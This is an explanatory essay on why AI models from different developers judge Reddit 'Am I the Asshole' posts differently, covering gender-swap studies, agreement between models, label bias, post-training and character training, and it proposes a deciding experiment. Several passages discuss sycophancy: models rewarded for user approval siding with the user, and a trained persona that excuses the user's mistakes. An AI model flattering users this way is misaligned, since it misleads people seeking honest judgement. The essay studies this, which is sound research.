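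Some rewrites changed more than gender. If a male narrator with a pregnant wife became a woman, GPT-4o was instructed to make the narrator the pregnant one. In the example it was given, a sister who tells an exhausted wife to stop complaining becomes a brother who says it to the narrator. That makes the narrator the target of the remark, which could easily affect the verdict. For posts like this, Sharma and colleagues go too far in attributing differences between versions to gender alone.

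The crowd workers checked only the writing and the genders in the swapped stories. Nobody in the study judged who was to blame in them, so we don't know whether people would have changed their verdicts in the same way.

### Gender effects and gaps between models

For every gender combination, Qwen blamed narrators most often, followed by GPT-5 mini, Llama and the DeepSeek model. Changing the narrator's gender shifted each model's rate by less than two percentage points, which was smaller than any gap between models next to each other in this ranking. Changing the other party's gender had a larger effect, and for GPT-5 mini it was about as large as the gap between it and Qwen. GPT-5 mini blamed narrators in 21% to 23% of posts when the other party was a woman, slightly more often than Qwen did when the other party was a man.

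### Contested posts

Both groups left out the posts on which Reddit was most divided. Li and colleagues removed ambiguous or contested cases, and Sharma and colleagues required 70% agreement. In the gender study, posts on which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict had an average of 84% agreement, compared with 88% for the rest. This suggests that verdicts on contested posts might change more often, but the difference is small and all of these posts were already fairly clear. It also doesn't show whether changes on divided posts would favour women as consistently.

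## Whether the differences come from what each developer trained for

On the contested posts, GPT-4.1 cleared most narrators and Gemini 2.0 Flash blamed most of them. One explanation is that OpenAI trained its model to have a forgiving character and Google trained its model to have a stern one. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of writing, which is called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and act as an assistant, which is called post-training. Character training is the part of post-training meant to give the model particular values and manners.

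Even if a tendency arises in post-training, the developer may not have intended it. A model could learn to judge people sternly from example answers that nobody chose for their sternness. The tendency might also be missing from the developer's next model.

### What developers say they want

Developers disclose only part of how they train character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Developers hope to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how they should behave.

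Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models against the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, which they call the only detailed specification publicly available then. They describe constitutions such as Anthropic's as mostly high-level, with principles based on sources like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. If they are right, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had no comparable public text at the time from which to predict their models' verdicts. Documents published since then can't explain the verdicts of models trained earlier.

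The Model Spec principles that Zhang and colleagues discuss don't mention AITA, so the second column of this table is an inference about how a model following each principle might judge a post.

| Principle in the Model Spec | Likely effect on AITA verdicts |
|---|---|
| Assume best intentions | More verdicts that clear the narrator, who is the user |
| Assume an objective point of view | No special leniency for the narrator, and perhaps more ESH, NAH or INFO |
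| Push back politely on requests that run counter to the user's interests | YTA where the narrator was wrong, in gentle language |

GPT-4.1's low rate of blaming the narrator fits the first principle but fits the second less well, since the model usually blamed the other party after hearing only the narrator's side. But the principles favor different responses, so either a lenient or a strict OpenAI model could seem consistent with the document.

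Models also disagree about what the document requires. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether replies by OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, and o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If capable models interpret the same principles so differently, it's hard to see how anyone could derive a specific distribution of verdicts from those principles.

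Training for open-mindedness might lead Anthropic's models to use NAH often, because a judge who takes both perspectives seriously will often find both reasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used NAH more than GPT-4.1 or Gemini on the contested posts, but on the earlier, more ordinary posts, Claude Haiku used it less often than Reddit users did.

### Values that differ by developer

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that developers' models differ in character. They generated more than 410,000 requests in which two values conflict, such as one from a user who wants to guarantee savings to a company's board without caveats. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, then had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each model's reply apart from the others.

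On the requests that divided the models most, many values varied clearly by developer. Claude models more often showed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity", Gemini and Grok more often showed "emotional depth" and "critical thinking", and OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency and professional excellence. Other values, such as business effectiveness, did not vary this way. As in the debate study, the list of values came from conversations with Claude. Here a Claude model also did the labelling, which adds to the risk of bias.

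It is hard to predict from these values how much blame a model will assign. Claude Haiku was among the most lenient models in the seven-model study, even though concern for ethical responsibility might make a judge strict. Gemini 2.0 Flash blamed the most narrators, which is not what emotional depth seems to suggest. Attention to feelings could also make a judge stricter by drawing attention to who got hurt, and several models in the study did blame narrators more when their explanations invoked feelings. But if emotional depth can explain both leniency and strictness after the fact, it doesn't predict which a model will show.

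Zhang and colleagues also found extensive disagreement among models from the same developer. They scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured a value, and counted a request as divisive when the standard deviation of the scores was at least 1.5. After they removed similar requests, OpenAI's five models were this divided on 26,295 requests and Anthropic's five on 20,790. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini differed by at least three points on 10,160.

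OpenAI trained all five of its models to comply with the same specification. In a sample of 1,000 requests that the models answered differently, all five replies passed the compliance check in 17.9% of cases. A specification can therefore allow quite different answers, and two models trained on it could easily reach different verdicts about a narrator while both complied.

### Same developer, same posts

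If each developer gave its models a fixed character, two models from the same developer should agree with each other more than with other developers' models. The seven-model study allows a direct test because every model judged the same posts under the same instructions. The next table gives the alphas from Sachdeva and van Nuenen, along with estimates of raw agreement and kappa based on each model's verdict shares and assuming the ordinary version of alpha.

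| Pair | Same developer? | Alpha | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Yes | 0.31 | 64% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 and Gemma | Yes | −0.08 | 55% | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 | No | 0.33 | 85% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | No | 0.32 | 78% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 and Claude Haiku | No | 0.27 | 76% | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 | No | 0.14 | 62% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku | No | 0.13 | 61% | 0.20 |

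Claude Haiku agreed with Google's PaLM 2 about as well as GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-4. Google's two models agreed no more often than their verdict rates would produce by chance. OpenAI's two models also differed in severity. GPT-3.5 answered YTA on 31% of posts and GPT-4 on 13%, so a description of OpenAI's models based on only one of them would misrepresent the other.

Random variation alone doesn't explain why models from the same developer didn't agree more. Given how consistently each model repeated its own verdicts, the highest alpha possible was about 0.71 for the OpenAI pair and about 0.76 for Claude Haiku and PaLM 2. Dividing each pair's actual alpha by its limit gives 0.43 for both. PaLM 2 and Gemma could have reached about 0.52, even though Gemma often changed its own verdicts.

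GPT-3.5 agreed more with GPT-4 than with Claude Haiku or PaLM 2, which suggests that models from the same developer may judge alike. But GPT-4 also agreed with Reddit more than the other models did, so GPT-3.5 may have been matching the more obvious verdicts rather than anything specific to OpenAI. Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that GPT-4 agreed about equally with three other proprietary models because their developers had similar aims in post-training. If so, the shared tendency would be common to commercial chatbots in general.

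OpenAI's models resemble each other more in their explanations than in their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its language, then plotted the explanations in two dimensions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlapped considerably, and both overlapped less with Claude and Llama 2. PaLM 2 and Gemma were each separate from the other models. Two models can evidently use similar wording and still disagree about who was at fault, so similar wording is poor evidence of a shared moral outlook. The plot also reflects the length and structure of the explanations.

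Differences in model size weaken this test. Gemma is much smaller than PaLM 2, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in both capability and generation. A small model trained for the same character as a large one might still misread the story or favor whichever label came first, so the two could disagree even if the developer had a consistent aim. A fairer comparison would use two models of similar size from each developer.

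### Other explanations for the differences

Several other causes could produce a steady verdict profile. They make partly different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data that includes Reddit | The model leans towards Reddit's verdicts before any post-training |
| Preference for certain labels | Verdict shares change when the labels or their order change, even if the story doesn't |
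| Model size | Small models judge erratically, and large models from different developers resemble each other |
| Rewards for user approval | The model is softer on a narrator who is the user than on the same person described by someone else |
| Reaction to the prompt | The ranking of models depends on the instructions |
| Trained character | The profile lasts across prompts and model versions, and changes when character training changes |

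Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose recent posts to limit overlap with training data, as in the seven-model study. Using recent posts does not remove the influence of general habits learned from years of older AITA threads, where NTA is by far the most common verdict. Testing models before post-training would show how strong those habits are.

The evidence for label preference is stronger. Mistral apparently took the word "asshole" literally, and new labels may have caused some of the verdict changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva attributed to point of view. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found the same problem in other moral dilemmas. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' judgements. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld, because the way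 researchers presented the options had biased the results.

Size explains the similarity of the larger models in the seven-model study reasonably well, but the small models did not share a lean. Gemma and Mistral disagreed strongly, with an alpha of −0.49, and Llama 2 had negative alphas with both. At most, small size made a model more likely to have an unusual profile, without determining which one. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares open models at two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and with two kinds of post-training, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. It links both size and kind of training to the gap between a model's judgment of what someone should do and its prediction of what they would do. Comparisons therefore need to control for size even when one developer made all the models.

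Rewarding models for user approval could plausibly make them lenient, since users may rate an answer higher when it takes their side. However, recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were no more lenient towards first-person narrators than towards the same people described in the third person, which counts against the idea that they simply learned to side with the user. A model could still have learned from user ratings to avoid criticising anyone, which would make it lenient in both versions.

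Gemini's verdicts changed so much under the debate instructions that its reaction to the prompt clearly explains part of its profile. Reaction to the prompt can't explain all the differences between the models, since GPT-4.1 remained the most lenient of the three. Some of these explanations also overlap with post-training. A habit of preferring one label or pleasing the user may come from how a developer trained the model, though the developer probably did not intend it as part of the model's character.

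### One model before and after chatbot training

Comparing finished models from different developers can't show whether pretraining or post-training caused a difference, because developers differ in both. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) instead compares versions of the same model. It first compares several chatbots with people on realistic dilemmas. The chatbots usually endorsed doing nothing over acting, and this omission bias was stronger than people's. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

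One of the experiments, with 491 human participants, used dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the researchers asked about both a behaviour and its opposite, in the form "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?". The difference between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

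Answering "no" to "Am I the asshole?" clears the narrator, so a model that tends to say "no" would look lenient. In the paired test, it might clear both tellers of one conflict without favouring either. Omission bias, a preference for inaction, would have a narrower effect. Many AITA narrators have refused a favour or stayed away from an event, and a model with this bias should be easier on them than on narrators who did something. Researchers could check this in the verdicts they have already collected by sorting the posts into acts and refusals.

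Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that one version had only pretraining, another had further training for use as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training doesn't produce the biases with every kind of data.

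This is good evidence that chatbot training can create a lasting tendency in moral judgements, but weaker evidence about character, because chatbot training combines instruction-following, safety and human preferences, and the comparison doesn't separate them. It also covers a single family of models, so it can't explain why OpenAI's models judge differently from Google's. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. Meta presumably didn't want a model that says "no" regardless of the question, so the verdicts would be an unintended result of its training.

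Some moral tendencies are present before post-training. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 3, an open model, on scenarios where one option breaks a moral rule. The base model already put more probability on the violating option when it had to act than when it had to judge. The difference was 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it remained after post-training. One stage of post-training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, moved the model a further 0.011 towards the advantageous option even when nothing was at stake. The comparison with the base model is tentative, because a model without post-training doesn't respond to instructions in the same way.

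### How training data can shift a model's views

Two sets of experiments trained models under controlled conditions, so they come closer to showing how developers' choices matter, but both used opinion questions instead of AITA posts.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular sets of example answers, WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) and Alpaca (artificial, task-oriented examples). At regular points during training, they asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

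The choice of training examples made a large difference. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made the model more neutral because the dataset's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often gave cautious, neutral replies. One developer's model can thus influence the views another developer's model expresses through training data, even if the second developer didn't intend to copy them.

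The next stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed models' views much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the two answers in a pair often expressed nearly the same values. Some changes weren't trivial, though, and one training method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. When they built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, this stage could reshape a model's views, and the result depended on the training method.

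Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They selected survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and mixed the groups' answers in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models in five ways.

When asked reworded versions of questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples favoured one group, a model would side with that group on more than 70% of the questions where it chose either group's answer. The models also favoured that group on questions the training had not covered, though less strongly. How a model was trained affected the exaggeration more than which base model was used, and letting models reason before answering reduced it.

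Something similar could happen with AITA. If a developer's example answers reassured users somewhat more often than they criticised them, the finished model might reassure users far more often, even about conflicts unlike any in the examples. A slight imbalance that nobody noticed could then produce a wide gap between two companies' models. The effect may differ in size, though, because an AITA verdict requires the model to interpret a long story rather than choose a short, fixed survey answer.

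Results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that a tendency can come from training and still change with the prompt. They tried to shift the trained models' answers by several means, including some that left the models themselves unchanged. One of these, called Override, changed 58% of answers from two-stage models that had been neutral after both stages, but only 2% from models that had leaned Republican since the first stage. Weak or recent preferences may change more easily under new instructions than strong, early ones. Gemini's change under the debate instructions could mean that post-training gave it only a weak tendency to blame narrators.

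### Training a chosen character

Maiya and colleagues trained character deliberately and published their method. They started with finished chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and gave each model eleven personas. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. One statement for the humorous persona is that it isn't afraid to tease gently.

Training had two stages. First, a larger model read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character, while the smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without seeing the statements. The researchers trained the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. Next, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those texts.

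To measure the effect of character training, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to say which it had chosen. Another model guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before character training, and 0.87 afterwards when the models were trained on the same persona.

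The three models came from Meta, Alibaba and Google, so deliberate training can override many of the differences in manner between developers' models. It is therefore plausible that companies' own character training also has a strong effect. But Maiya and colleagues emphasise that their training changes manner more than content. In their main example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all refuse, each in its own style. Perhaps a caring model and a sarcastic one would also both answer YTA and differ only in how they phrased it.

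Three of the personas seem the most likely to affect verdicts. The sycophantic persona always agrees with the user and excuses their mistakes, so it should answer NTA to almost any story. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths, so it should side with Reddit more often on posts where the narrator was in the wrong. The "loving" persona validates feelings and cares about all living beings, so it might prefer NAH. The trait rankings can't confirm these predictions, because the models' choices between single words don't directly show whom they would blame.

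### A steady order that later reversed

The best argument for a developer's influence is that the models fell in the same order of severity on the contested posts, in the forced-choice test and on the English posts that Li and colleagues used. OpenAI's model was the most lenient, Anthropic's was next and Google's was the strictest. Together, the three research groups tested three OpenAI models, two from Anthropic and three from Google, so unrelated quirks would be unlikely to produce the same order each time. The values in the models' explanations also differed.

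Consistent results across repeated runs show that a model's pattern of assigning blame is real, but they don't show what caused it. A finished model is fixed software, so it will tend to behave consistently under fixed instructions whatever produced the pattern.

The order looks much less like a permanent feature of the developers when older and newer models are compared. In the seven-model study, Google's PaLM 2 blamed 9% of narrators, Claude Haiku 12% and GPT-4 18%, the reverse of the later order. Each comparison used the same posts for all its models, so differences between the posts are unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Meta's models changed even more. Llama 2 7B blamed the narrator on 84% of posts, whereas Llama 3.1 70B did so on 6% to 11% in the gender experiment, although the two models judged different posts and differ greatly in size.

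Among the newest models tested, the large gap between Google and OpenAI had disappeared on posts where Reddit blamed the narrator. If each company had a settled view of how strictly to judge people, their models should not have changed places in strictness within about two years. The companies could have changed their aims, but without documents that describe those aims in enough detail, a deliberate change can't be distinguished from an accidental one.

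Post-training probably causes a good part of the differences. The experiments show that it can create lasting tendencies, and that modest differences in data or method are enough. There is little evidence that developers intended the particular tendencies seen on AITA. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged differently, but neither result reliably indicates how OpenAI's or Google's next model will judge.

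### An experiment that would decide it

To test the role of character directly, a researcher could take checkpoints (saved copies) of one model from before and after character training and have them judge the same AITA posts under several prompts. Both copies would have the same size, pretraining and earlier post-training.

Much of the material for a test already exists. Maiya and colleagues released their 33 character-trained models, so these and the three original models could each judge 1,000 posts. Four prompts would address the main doubts about earlier studies: one asking for a verdict using the forum's five labels, one using neutral labels about fault, one asking for an explanation before the verdict, and one simply asking for advice. That comes to 144,000 verdicts, not much more than the roughly 129,000 that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected on rewritten posts. The sample should include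 posts where Reddit blamed the narrator, posts where it didn't, and both sides' accounts of some conflicts.

Suppose the three original models blamed 20%, 35% and 60% of narrators. If all three blamed about 40% after training on the "flourishing" persona, and about 10% after training on the sycophantic one, character training would be determining the verdicts. If the rates stayed at 20%, 35% and 60% while the tone of the explanations changed, it would affect only the tone. The mathematical and poetic personas would serve as controls, because neither is obviously related to blame. A large shift under those would suggest that any extra training changes the verdicts.

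The change would also have to appear under all four prompts. If the sycophantic version cleared more narrators only when the prompt contained the word "asshole", the training would have changed its reaction to that label. Having the model judge each side's account of the same dispute would show whether a more lenient model had become kinder to everyone or sided with whoever was writing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of post-training on moral arguments, uses a similar check, measuring how often the model sides with the narrator in 1,391 everyday advice posts. It measures consistency separately, since a model can give more consistent verdicts while still accepting whatever the user claims.

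A second comparison should start with a base model, to show which tendencies existed before post-training. Base models often fail to answer in the requested format, so researchers would have to measure the probability that the base model assigns to each verdict, and test the post-trained model in the same way. OLMo 3 would suit this comparison because its base and instruction-tuned versions are both available, and researchers could add character training with the method that Maiya and colleagues published.

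Neither comparison would show how character training affected the verdicts of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's own models. Only those companies have checkpoints of their commercial models from before and after character training. They could run the same posts through both and publish the verdict shares. As a weaker test, outside researchers could train copies of one open model on different companies' published principles. If the copy trained on OpenAI's principles gave verdicts like those of OpenAI's models, and the copy trained on Anthropic's gave verdicts like Claude's, that would be the first good evidence that the verdicts follow from what the developers say they want.
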